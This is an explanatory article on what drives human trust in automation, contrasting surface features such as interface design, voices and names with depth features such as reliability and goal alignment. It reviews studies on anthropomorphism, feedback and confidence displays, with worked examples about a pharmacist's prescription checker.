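# What makes people trust automation: the look and feel of the interface compared with reliability and shared goals

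## What trust in automation is, and which features count as surface or depth

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold towards technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, alarms, navigation aids, diagnostic programs and chatbots. Research on this trust goes back to the 1970s and belongs mostly to human factors, the discipline that studies how people and technical systems work together. The practical concern is that people rely too heavily on some machines and refuse others that would help them. Their trust comes partly from surface features, meaning a machine's look, voice and manner, and partly from depth features, meaning how often the machine is right and whether it works towards what its user wants.

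A hospital pharmacist might use two programs that check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, each of which gives wrong advice on one prescription in twenty. One has a tidy blue screen, a name and a pleasant recorded voice, while the other prints lines of grey text. If the pharmacist double-checks the grey program's advice but accepts the blue program's without checking, something other than the error rate may well be influencing that choice. The two programs may still deserve different levels of trust, because the blue program's maker may take money from a drug company, or its mistakes may affect children's doses while the grey program's affect vitamins.

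### An attitude, and the behaviour it leads to

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Without those last two conditions, the person would have no need for trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that trust requires the person to believe an unwelcome outcome is possible. Few people trust a pocket calculator in this sense, since it hardly occurs to them that it could be wrong.

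Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, so people may not rely on automation they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up is more trouble than the task is worth. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed as well as they did. In another study they cite, people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though they reported preferring the automated aids.

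For this reason, a questionnaire and a log of button presses can disagree without either being faulty. The questionnaire records reported trust, while the log records what researchers often call behavioural trust, which is strictly an attitude inferred from reliance. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, however, accepts either a stated intention to use the machine or actual use of it as the measure of trust. This is easier to work with, but it makes people who trust a machine hard to distinguish from people who are too busy to do without it.

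Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust falls short of it. If the pharmacist thinks the blue program never errs and the grey one errs half the time, the pharmacist overtrusts the first and distrusts the second. Both mistakes can do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system failed and whose crew let it drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

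Two other terms describe how finely trust varies with capability. Resolution is the degree to which trust differs between good machines and poor ones. If a new version of the grey program cuts its errors from one in twenty to one in two hundred and the pharmacist's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, the pharmacist might rightly trust a program on antibiotics but doubt it on children's doses.

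Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph, with trust on one axis and capability on the other. This assumes that the two share a scale, but a trust rating of five out of seven has no obvious equivalent in errors per hundred prescriptions. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, suggest a more practical check, which they take from Jacovi and colleagues. Researchers change the quality of the system and measure whether people's trust changes with it. This avoids the problem of scale, but someone whose trust was always too high would still pass if it rose and fell at the right times, so the check is closer to a test of resolution than of calibration.

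More trust is not good in itself, and Lee and See's first design recommendation is to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. An attractive interface could even improve calibration if it led a sceptical pharmacist to use a program that deserved trust, but it would also encourage the pharmacist to use a program that didn't deserve it.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the possible grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and ability to carry out the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. They match these grounds with ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities identified in research on trust between people.

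Reliability clearly belongs to performance. Goal alignment, the match between what the automation is built to achieve and what its user wants, belongs less clearly to purpose. Lee and See describe purpose partly as the degree to which people use the automation within the range its designers intended. That description suits a cockpit or a paper mill, where designer and operator mostly want the same thing, but it suits other products less well. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, imagine an information kiosk that lists only the restaurants that pay fees to its owner. The kiosk does what its designer intended, and every address on its screen may be correct. It fails on benevolence, the other part of Lee and See's idea of purpose, which concerns whether the motives behind the machine agree with the user's.

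Lee and See note that a machine has no motives of its own in the ordinary sense but embodies its designers' intentions, and that users may attribute other intentions to it. They caution against assuming that findings about trust between people also apply to machines. For example, research on close relationships found that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their record, but this may not hold for a prescription checker.

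People also infer one basis of trust from another. They take a run of good results as evidence of a sound method, and a sound method as evidence that the designer had the user's interests in mind. They can also reason in the opposite direction, which matters when a machine is new and has no record. In one study that Lee and See describe, operators who had read about what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen much of its performance.

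Process lies between reliability and goals, and it is hard to classify because it belongs partly to the machine and partly to the user's understanding of the machine. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, so a loan officer has no reason to follow it. Then the officer learns from an explanation that the model tends to be right about some groups of applicants and wrong about others. The officer can now sensibly trust it in some cases and ignore it in the rest, although only the officer's knowledge has changed and the model's overall accuracy is the same as before.

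Sometimes a designer must choose between the two sides of process, how well the algorithms perform and how easily people can follow them, because the algorithms that perform best can be very hard to follow. Lee and See think a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, because people can judge when to rely on it. They leave open how often that happens and how far training or a better display could remove the conflict.

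### How information becomes trust

The same fact can affect a person's trust in different ways. In the analytic process, the user weighs evidence to estimate how likely the machine is to be right and how serious a mistake would be, as a careful engineer might with a test report. Lee and See doubt that this describes much of everyday trust, since even experts seldom make such calculations consciously.

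The analogical route takes less effort. The user places the machine in a familiar category and trusts it as much as things in that category usually deserve. People trust an engineer they have never met because they know the training and regulation behind the title. Reputation and gossip work the same way. False alarms usually make people slower to respond, but Lee and See cite research in which rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

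The affective route is trust based on feeling. Users feel at ease when a machine behaves as they expect and uneasy when it doesn't, often before they can say why. Lee and See give this route the greatest weight and argue that feeling shapes analysis more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy participants showed a stress response in the skin, and began to avoid the risky choices, before they consciously recognised those choices as risky. This suggests that feeling can guide decisions in general, but it is only indirect evidence about how a pharmacist comes to trust what is on a screen.

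Surface features affect trust mainly through analogy and feeling. A clean layout may remind people of products from careful firms, and a warm voice may be pleasant to hear. Good etiquette, which means communicating as a considerate person would, for example by not interrupting, can work in both ways. Lee and See suggest that people infer how a machine will perform from its etiquette, and they warn that this inference may be wrong. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) attributes emotional trust in AI mainly to human-like appearance and behaviour, including details as small as a name.

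Liao and Sundar draw on persuasion research to distinguish two ways people judge whether to trust a system. In systematic processing, people examine the content, and in heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb to a cue. Which one a person uses depends on motivation and ability, so a pharmacist with a long queue is more likely to judge a program by how it looks. People can also apply rules of thumb to information that designers meant them to analyze. Liao and Sundar describe an "explainability heuristic", in which users take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without studying what it says.

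The routes match the kinds of feature only roughly, though. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by the colour of the fire, the sounds of the boiler and certain smells, and who felt uneasy when a computer screen replaced them. The operator's confidence came through the senses and feeling, but those sights and sounds carried real information about how the boiler was running. Whether a feature counts as surface must therefore depend on its connection to the machine, not on the route by which it affects trust.

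### A test for sorting features

According to Lee and See, trust in many cases depends on surface features of the interface with "no obvious link to the true capabilities of the system". One of their examples is an online survey of over 1,400 people, which found that the credibility of websites depended heavily on a "real world feel", created by features such as quick responses, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. A street address is not purely a surface feature, though, because it tells a visitor something about the people behind the site.

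Tseng and Fogg, whom Lee and See cite, call belief based on simple inspection "surface credibility" and distinguish it from "experienced credibility", which comes from first-hand use. Fogg later preferred the word "earned" to "experienced", according to Mattus (2007) in *Finding Credible Information*. These terms describe how people come to believe a machine, whereas this section is about the features they respond to. "Depth" is less established as the opposite of "surface", but it is a convenient label for properties of the automation itself that affect whether it will serve its user, chiefly its reliability and its goals.

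To distinguish surface features from depth features, suppose engineers secretly made the system less capable, or changed its goals, and touched nothing else. A feature that would stay the same is a surface feature, and one that would change is either a depth feature or a display that reports one. For example, accuracy is a property of the prescription checker, while the accuracy figure on its screen reports that property and can go out of date. This test is similar to Liao and Sundar's relevance condition, which a cue meets if it reflects the system's ability, intentions or process. They give the look of the design as an example of a prominent cue that fails the condition.

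A feature that passes the test may still not help anyone. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) model how a system's actual trustworthiness becomes perceived trustworthiness. As *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) summarises it, users must first detect and use the cues the system provides. The model also makes actual trustworthiness depend partly on the standards of the person judging. Goal alignment also depends partly on the user. It can fail because the user's aims have changed while the machine has stayed the same, which a test about changes to the machine will miss.

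A colour scheme seems clearly to be a surface feature when it has no link to how the system performs, since a blue screen stays blue even if a worse model replaces the one behind it. But colour and brightness can carry information if a designer ties them to it. In a signal-detection experiment that Lee and See report, the brightness of the display marked how reliable each source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Brightness was more than a surface feature in that display because it would have changed with the reliability.

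A human voice is likewise a surface feature if it changes only how the output sounds, since a worse program can read out worse advice in the same pleasant tone. The words themselves are not a surface feature, because they are the advice.

Whether a confidence display is surface or depth depends on where the number comes from. A permanent badge reading "95% accurate" is surface, however technical it looks, because it would stay the same even if the program behind it got much worse. A figure that the system computes for each case may fall as the system gets worse, but it may also stay high while the answers deteriorate, so nobody can classify it just by looking at the screen.

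Response speed can be a surface or depth feature, depending on the machine. For a collision warning, speed is part of performance, since a correct warning that arrives late is useless. For a program that checks tomorrow's prescriptions, a half-second difference doesn't affect the patient. A quick reply may come from an efficient system or from one that does less checking, and a designer can add a delay for effect. The test fails here unless one knows what causes the speed.

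Whether a brand name counts as surface or depth depends on the period considered. The name stays the same on the day engineers degrade the program, but years of bad advice would damage it, which gives a firm a reason to keep its products sound. Liao and Sundar separate trust in the company from trust in the model, yet they accept reviews, audits and outside oversight as relevant evidence about a model. They also favour cues that are expensive to produce, because these are harder to fake. An established name is more expensive to produce than a colour scheme. Still, a firm can put a good name on a poor product, and buyers will not know for a while.

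Published lists of design features mix surface and depth. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted the influences on trust into three layers: a person's general disposition, the situation, and what the person learns about the system. Their design recommendations, as Sheridan lists them, concern appearance, ease of use, communication, transparency and level of control. Appearance is mostly surface. Communication includes both the tone of a message and its content. Transparency, if it is honest, gives users information about depth features but is not itself one. Level of control changes how much of the work is left to the user, so it is more than a feature of the interface. Ease of use counts as surface under the test because it would stay the same if the system secretly became less accurate, but a pharmacist who misreads a cluttered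 screen will still make mistakes that the program did not make.

Whether a feature counts as surface or depth also depends on what the machine is for. Sheridan compares the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor with an espresso maker. For the reactor mechanism, statistical reliability is critical and almost nothing else matters. The owner of an espresso maker may return it because they cannot stand the colour, even if it works perfectly, since the colour is part of what they paid for.

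## How appearance, voice and names affect trust

The colour of a bank's website may affect whether customers trust the bank with their money. Lee and See cite a study of online banking screens by Kim and Moon (1998), in which cool colours and a balanced layout could increase trust, although neither affects whether a payment reaches the right account.

Feeling and analogy could both produce such an effect. Users may also reason that a carefully designed screen probably comes from people who also took care with the program behind it. They are then treating appearance as evidence about the makers, and in some circumstances it is good evidence.

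### Visual design

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site’s Credibility?*, asked 2,684 people to each assess two live websites on a similar topic. The study covered 100 sites in ten categories, including health, news and finance. The researchers then sorted participants' 2,440 comments by the site features each one mentioned, which could be more than one.

| Feature mentioned | Share of comments |
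|---|---|
| Look of the design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| The company's motives | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name and reputation | 14.1% |
| Identity of the site's operator | 8.8% |
| Past experience with the site | 4.6% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |

Fogg and colleagues found that comments about layout, typography and colour were about three times as common as comments about accuracy or motives. They add that participants seemed to judge the people or organisation behind a site by its visual appeal. This fits the idea that users treat design as a sign of the maker's care, but users could also make the same comments because they liked the site in general.

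In an earlier poll, 1,500 American internet users said that features such as a privacy policy were vital to a site's credibility. Fogg and colleagues explain the mismatch by separating what people notice from how they interpret it. People may sincerely say that privacy policies are important, but a policy they never open cannot change what they think of the site.

The percentages count what people mentioned, so they do not measure how much the design changed anyone's judgement. *How does Web Credibility Relate to Web Design?*, a blog post critical of the study, objects that participants did little more than look at the sites, and that people who were really using a site would care more about its content. A companion study partly supports this objection. Eight health experts and seven finance experts assessed the same sites in their own fields, and they paid far less attention to how the sites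 looked and more to the quality of the information. Experts can judge the content directly, so they rely less on the design. However, the group was small, and the researchers asked the experts for detailed written assessments, which may have made them read more carefully.

Ordinary participants mentioned design in 54.6% of their comments on finance sites, compared with 39.6% on news sites, even though visitors to finance sites risk losing money. One possible reason is that visitors can judge a news story by reading it but cannot inspect a bank's accounts.

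Pictures can affect how much people rely on automation, as well as how much they trust it. Lee and See describe research by Yeh and Wickens (2001) on automation that points out possible targets to the user. More realistic images made people trust and rely on the cues more. In another study that Lee and See cite, pilots became more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See link these findings to research on risk, in which vivid images and specific cases affect people's feelings more strongly than abstract figures do.

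The extra reliance is a mistake if one program draws the landscape and another marks the targets, because a sharper landscape then doesn't make the marks any more accurate. But if the target-finder works from the same camera image the user sees, a blurred image is a good reason to doubt its marks. Lee and See report that degraded images lowered trust in one target-cueing study. They suggest that designers could adjust image quality to promote appropriate trust, much as brightness marked the reliable sources in the signal-detection experiment.

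### A self-driving car called Iris

Unlike a tidy layout, a name and a voice encourage people to think of the machine as having a mind. Researchers call this anthropomorphism, a word that covers both giving a machine human features and perceiving human qualities in it. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, predicted that people would have more confidence in a machine's ability to do its job if it seemed able to think and sense its surroundings, much as they would rather ride with an attentive taxi driver than an absent-minded one.

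Researchers put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and described what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, gave it a female gender and played recordings of a human voice that followed nearly the same script.

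After about six minutes of driving, participants rated the car's mental abilities and their trust in it. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had designed to be practically unavoidable. The researchers expected people who trusted the car to stay calmer, so they recorded how much each participant's heart rate rose. They also had 42 students watch videos of the participants and rate how startled they looked.

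Participants gave Iris an average of 7.30 out of 10 for human-like mental abilities, compared with 5.86 for the nameless self-driving car and 2.63 for the ordinary one. The Iris group also stayed calmer in the crash than the group with the nameless car, by 0.68 standard deviations (a fairly large difference), and blamed the car and its makers less. On the trust questionnaire, though, the difference between the two self-driving cars was not statistically significant (p = .14). Waytz and colleagues got their overall result, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, by averaging the questionnaire items with the measures of calmness.

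Calmness is an uncertain sign of trust. Participants could do almost nothing to avoid the crash, so their reactions don't show whether they would have left the car in control if they had a choice. They may have stayed calm only because the voice was soothing. Heart rate and startle correlated only weakly, at 0.28, which makes it less likely that both were good measures of the same attitude.

To measure perceived humanness, Waytz and colleagues asked participants how smart the car was and how well it could sense, anticipate and plan. The answers are hard to separate from judgments of how well the car drives. The researchers report that perceived humanness statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust, but part of this result may be that people who thought the car more competent also trusted it more.

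### When human features make no difference

Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023), in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, found that giving an automated aid human features increased neither trust nor performance. In a task modelled on a control room, participants judged whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. But the study also found no evidence that participants saw the versions of the aid as differing in humanness, so it doesn't show whether an aid that seemed more human would increase trust or performance. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, a study of 51 people and an industrial robot, presenting the robot in human terms likewise changed neither how human it seemed nor how much people trusted it at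 first.

Iris was a stronger manipulation. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley explains that the team used the voice instructions to convey the presence of a mind, and gives the foresight of navigation systems as an example. The experimenter in the comparison group gave nearly the same information, but with Iris it came from the car, so the car appeared to know what lay ahead. Someone who trusted Iris more for that reason was responding to an apparent ability as well as a pleasant voice.

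The strength of the human features cannot be the whole explanation, because people in other experiments noticed such features but did not trust the machine more. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, had 98 students identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope. An advisory system, SAM, was right half the time. Some students saw a humanoid robot on the screen and others saw a camera lens. Students rated the robot as more human, but it had no detectable effect on their trust, how accurately they used the advice, or their confidence in accepting it.

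SAM's tone of voice did have an effect when it carried information. In one version, a falling tone marked the correct parts of the advice and a rising, questioning tone marked the incorrect part. Random rises and falls also made SAM seem more human than a monotone did, but the informative tones led to better results than either. Such tones are more than a surface feature because they indicate which advice is correct. Even the version with the lens had a man's name and voice, so the experiment shows only that adding a robot's face to that name and voice made little difference.

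In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) combined two bodies (a loudspeaker and a humanoid robot) with four voices that varied in how human they sounded. Body and voice each changed how human the machine seemed, but neither significantly changed trust. However, participants only watched a video of the machine. They had nothing to lose if it was wrong, so their answers may reveal little about trust in Lee and See's sense.

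The tasks also gave people different evidence for judging the machine. Carter and colleagues' students judged 96 ships and could see the haze and fog in which SAM tended to fail, whereas the drivers in the simulator spent only about twelve minutes on the two courses. People who know little about a machine have more reason to judge it by its manner. Carter and colleagues mention an experiment in which newcomers reported more trust in robots with human-like head movements until they understood what the robots could do.

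The results for Iris and for the reactor aid also conflict less than they seem. Waytz and colleagues found their clearest difference in heart rates and startled faces, which Cockram and colleagues did not use to measure success. When Waytz and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the two self-driving cars, they found no significant difference either. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, finds no clear causal effect of human-like design on trust in recent controlled studies, although it allows that an effect might develop over longer use.

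### Liking a voice and following its advice

People can like a human-like machine more but follow its advice less. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the researcher Scott-Sharoni. In one, participants answered trivia questions and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's. The more human they rated the system, the less often they changed their answers. This is only a correlation, since people who rate a machine as more human may differ in other ways. But in another experiment, on moral choices such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, participants preferred the human-like voice agent but listened more to the robotic one.

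Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. Users may group an adviser that has a robotic voice with calculators and measuring instruments, and one that has a human voice with people, who have opinions and make mistakes. If so, a familiar category can raise or lower reliance, depending on what the user thinks of it.

People can also rate a virtual character more highly when it resembles them, even if it is no more competent. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* reports a comparison of two characters with identical knowledge of game development. One looked generic, while the other had features that participants recognised as their own, such as their glasses or hairstyle. Participants rated the familiar character as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.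 Given Scott-Sharoni's results, these ratings do not necessarily mean that they would have followed its advice more often.

Engineers have also proposed avatars for machines that touch patients. ISPR's *Virtual avatars inspire trust in ultrasound robots* (2025) describes a system in which an animated assistant talks with the patient, answers questions and appears to control the ultrasound probe. The conversation may help a nervous patient through the scan. But a patient who believes the assistant is guiding the probe misunderstands how the robot works, and the assistant's calm manner doesn't show that the robot presses on the skin safely.

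Speech can affect trust even without a face. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several studies in which a voice made a system seem more human and more trustworthy than text alone. However, in a study that Lee and See describe, people trusted a system more when its voice was consistently synthetic than when it mixed synthetic and human speech. Lee and See also report that people may obey a spoken command when they would not act on a message that only gives information, and that more urgent warnings increased compliance even when many were false. Culture may also matter. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that a more human-like chatbot did not have the same effect on trust everywhere.

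### Names and product descriptions

Iris had a name, a gender and a voice, so the simulator experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examined the wording of product descriptions. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust a product described in human terms than one described without them. The combination of product type and kind of human-like wording seemed to matter more than whether the wording was human-like. The same wording could therefore raise trust in one product and lower it in another, leaving an average effect near zero. Participants also gave reasons for their choices that were unrelated to the wording, such as how much was at stake.

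The name of a driver-assistance system can mislead drivers if they take it as a description of what the system does. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. A driver who hears the name may think of an airliner that flies itself while the pilots rest. That driver would be trusting the car by analogy with aircraft autopilot, which most drivers have never seen pilots use. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 that crashed under autopilot because the pilots trusted it and failed to take manual control. A driver who knew about that crash might take the name as a reason to watch the road more closely.

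A name such as "lane-keeping assistance" is duller than a broad one, but it identifies the task and implies that the person at the wheel is still driving. The choice of name affects how specific the driver's trust is. A driver may have good reason to trust a system to stay in its lane on a motorway, but a broad name can encourage the same driver to trust it at a junction. An accurate manual may not correct this, since the driver sees the name on every journey and may read the manual only once.

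### Good design as evidence about the maker

People also judge a system's makers by its interface. Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, sort interface features by Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose, and treat purpose as users' impression of the designer's intentions. They built two versions of a dashboard that let users see who had accessed their data. Only one had a consistent colour scheme, readable buttons and a description of its functions. Twelve people tried both, and the results suggest that these features can increase trust. But everyone saw the better version first, and the worse one was also harder to use, so appearance may not explain the whole difference.

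Users may be right to distrust a program that looks careless. The look is weaker evidence when more careless makers also produce tidy screens. If half of all makers of prescription checkers are careful, and 90% of the careful ones but only 30% of the careless ones have tidy screens, a pharmacist who sees a tidy screen can raise the estimated chance that the maker is careful from 50% to 75%. An untidy screen lowers it to 12.5%.

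Now suppose that cheap templates let 85% of careless makers produce tidy screens. A tidy screen then raises the chance only to about 51%, while an untidy one still lowers it to 40%. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate why polish is weaker evidence when almost anyone can buy it, and why obvious carelessness can still be a useful warning.

Users can judge a system's reliability from the look of its screen only if the people who design the screen have some connection to those who build the rest of the system. In a small firm that makes software for checking drug combinations, the programmer who writes the error messages may also write the rules for the checks, so a misspelt drug name on the screen is a reason to worry about the rules. A large firm may buy its screen design from an agency that has never seen the rules, and the design is then poor evidence of their quality.

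Even when people rightly infer that a system was made with care, they can't infer that it shares their goals. The owner of Tseng and Fogg's restaurant kiosk could design and maintain it carefully and still favour the restaurants that pay. A fraudulent bank may spend more on its website than an honest one because it has nothing else to show customers.

Some design advice makes appearances less informative. Zieglmeier and Lehene recommend showing users details of security measures, such as a statement that the system is encrypting their data. They acknowledge that this makes users feel more secure without changing what the code does. Like a permanent accuracy badge, the statement would look the same if the system encrypted nothing.

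Attempts to look trustworthy can also backfire. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so. They also cite Riegelsberger and Sasse (2002), who found that some people may consider photographs on websites manipulative. Lee and See warn that such additions can also make a site harder to use. Carter and colleagues mention an industrial robot whose operators found its face distracting and trusted the robot less. Zieglmeier and Lehene cite evidence that people generally find text-based interfaces more credible than spoken or human-like ones, which conflicts with the studies in which a voice increased trust.

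Suspicion of the maker's motives could explain some of these reactions. A photograph of a smiling adviser on a bank's website may reassure visitors who think it shows a real employee, but those who recognise it as a stock photograph may wonder why the bank didn't show its own staff.

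## Feedback about what the machine is doing and how sure it is

A message on the screen, unlike a stock photograph, can carry information about the machine's work. If a prescription checker displays "no recent kidney results for this patient" only when the results are missing, the pharmacist has a reason to check that prescription more carefully.

Feedback is the output an interface gives the user about the system's state, planned actions, confidence or results. Its form, such as colour or sound, is a surface feature, but its content can describe a depth feature, such as how reliable the system is in the current case. Some feedback looks informative but contains no information about the system.

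Feedback about state tells people what the machine is doing now, such as that a car has stopped steering itself. Feedback about intention tells them what it will do next and what it is set to achieve. This helps people such as rail signallers, who need to predict the machine they work around, and it can reveal that the machine's goal differs from the user's. If a navigation aid displays "avoiding toll roads", a driver in a hurry can see that it is not looking for the fastest route. Feedback about confidence estimates how likely a particular answer is to be right, and a chatbot may express it in words instead of a number. Feedback about results comes afterwards and is the only kind that can show whether the confidence was justified.

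### Displays that track what the machine can do

Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) used about the simplest feedback possible in a signal-detection experiment, where brightness marked the reliable sources. Participants decided whether nine graphical elements together showed a signal or only noise, and they did best when brightness guided them. The experimenters ensured that the brightness was correct, and they measured decisions instead of trust.

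Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested a much fuller display. Their 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, and an aid called the Recommender suggested one. The aid was right on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. With "medium" transparency, participants saw how the aid scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. With "high" transparency, they also saw how the aid had calculated those scores. If it had overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, so participants could spot the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

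Participants had to choose a vehicle and also judge whether the aid's information was accurate. When the aid proposed the right vehicle, they got both answers right 94% of the time with the fuller display and 88% with the simpler one. They also reached correct decisions faster with the fuller display, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. With the simpler display, people made worse use of good advice from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid, and the fuller display removed most of that gap.

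Participants' trust ratings followed the aid's reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the 90% aid and 2.30 for the 65% aid. The transparency of the display made no detectable difference. Participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, and the instructions had already described it as either "highly" or "only reasonably" reliable, so they hardly needed a chart to form a general opinion of it, though the chart did help them decide whether to accept a particular proposal.

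It did not help them catch more of the aid's wrong proposals. With the fuller display, which showed the information needed to spot the errors, people rejected 76% of the wrong proposals from the 65%-reliable aid but 65% of those from the 90%-reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people who had seen the aid succeed so often stopped studying the chart. They did not track eye movements, so they cannot rule out that people looked at the chart and misunderstood it.

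In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) put 40 people in a simulated car that could steer and control its speed but sometimes handed the steering back, for instance in sharp bends or thick fog. One group had a screen that showed only which functions were on. The other group also had a cloud symbol that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, along with warning tones and vibrations in the steering wheel. Everyone drove in three sessions over three weeks.

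Trust rose only in the group with the richer display, by a median of one point out of ten. That display also improved drivers' knowledge of the system's limits in bends and traffic jams, but not in fog or where the road markings had worn away. When the automation handed back the steering, the display improved driving only in fog, where drivers strayed an average of 0.29 metres from the lane's centre instead of 0.43. Drivers also found the richer display more demanding.

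It is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The automation was the same in both groups and failed in the same places. When asked whether the cruise control could always brake to match a slower vehicle (it could not), the better-informed group averaged 3.76 on a scale where 10 was the correct answer, so many of them still had it wrong. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that more information about the automation reassures drivers. If so, part of the rise in trust came from the amount of feedback, and a less accurate display would also have produced it.

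Other displays have produced no clear effect on trust. In *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, Ingram (2023) gave users of an image classifier several displays of its confidence and, in a later experiment, heat maps showing which parts of each picture had influenced its answer. People reported understanding the classifier better with the heat maps, but the results on trust were inconclusive.

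### When good feedback lowers trust

Feedback can lower trust, though designers often add it to raise trust. Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, asked 30 people to work with a mobile robot that had to stay out of a "no-go" zone. They marked the zone with plastic cones, with virtual cones on a phone, or by clicking on a map. Some then received matching feedback: the robot drove around the zone, a virtual fence appeared on the phone, or the map showed the zone in red.

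The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and, indirectly, by how people protected breakable objects. Someone who trusts the robot can leave a fragile object near the edge of the zone, or draw a small zone around it. Feedback tended to reduce trust on most of the indirect measures. People who had watched the robot drive around drew zones averaging about 14,500 square centimetres, compared with 9,300 for people who had marked the zone in the same way but received no feedback. On the questionnaire, however, watching the robot raised trust from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. The virtual fence was an exception and raised trust on several indirect measures too.

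Each average came from only about five people, and few of the differences were statistically clear. Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people expect more of robots than robots can do, and unconsciously adjust when they see one move. A simpler possibility is that people who watch a robot turn learn how much room it needs. They could then believe more firmly that it will respect the zone and still move the vase.

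*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment in which the reason for the lower trust is easier to see. Its analysis covered 196 people who searched simulated buildings for gunmen. A robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. At the lowest level of transparency, people saw only the robot's report and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had registered, and the highest added seven thermal images from inside the building.

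Akash and colleagues inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot, using a statistical model in which each person moves between high and low trust from one building to the next. In three of the four situations they modelled, the highest transparency was the most likely to move people from high trust to low. They attribute this to the thermal images, which let people see for themselves when the recommendation was faulty. People in the model's low-trust state rejected the recommendation more than 99% of the time, so "low trust" here is very close to disagreement, and the finding is more about reliance on single recommendations than about any settled attitude.

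Lower trust was often the right result here, because information that exposes real faults ought to reduce trust that began too high. The model estimated an 87% chance that a participant started with high trust, before the robot had done anything to earn it, and nobody had told participants how often it failed.

A display that lowers trust helps if people accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many right ones. If they reject right and wrong recommendations alike, the display has only made them warier. A single trust score can't distinguish between these outcomes.

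### What a confidence display is worth

Suppose a program recommends doses for 1,000 prescriptions and gets 700 right. It labels 500 "high confidence" and gets 475 of those (95%) right. It labels the other 500 "low confidence" and gets 225 (45%) right. A pharmacist working alone would get 65% right in either group.

| What the pharmacist does | Correct doses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 650 |
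| Follows every recommendation | 700 |
| Follows only "high" and works out the rest alone | 800 |

The third figure is the sum of the 475 correct "high" recommendations and 325, which is 65% of the remaining 500. The pharmacist does better than either the program or their own unaided judgement, although neither has improved.

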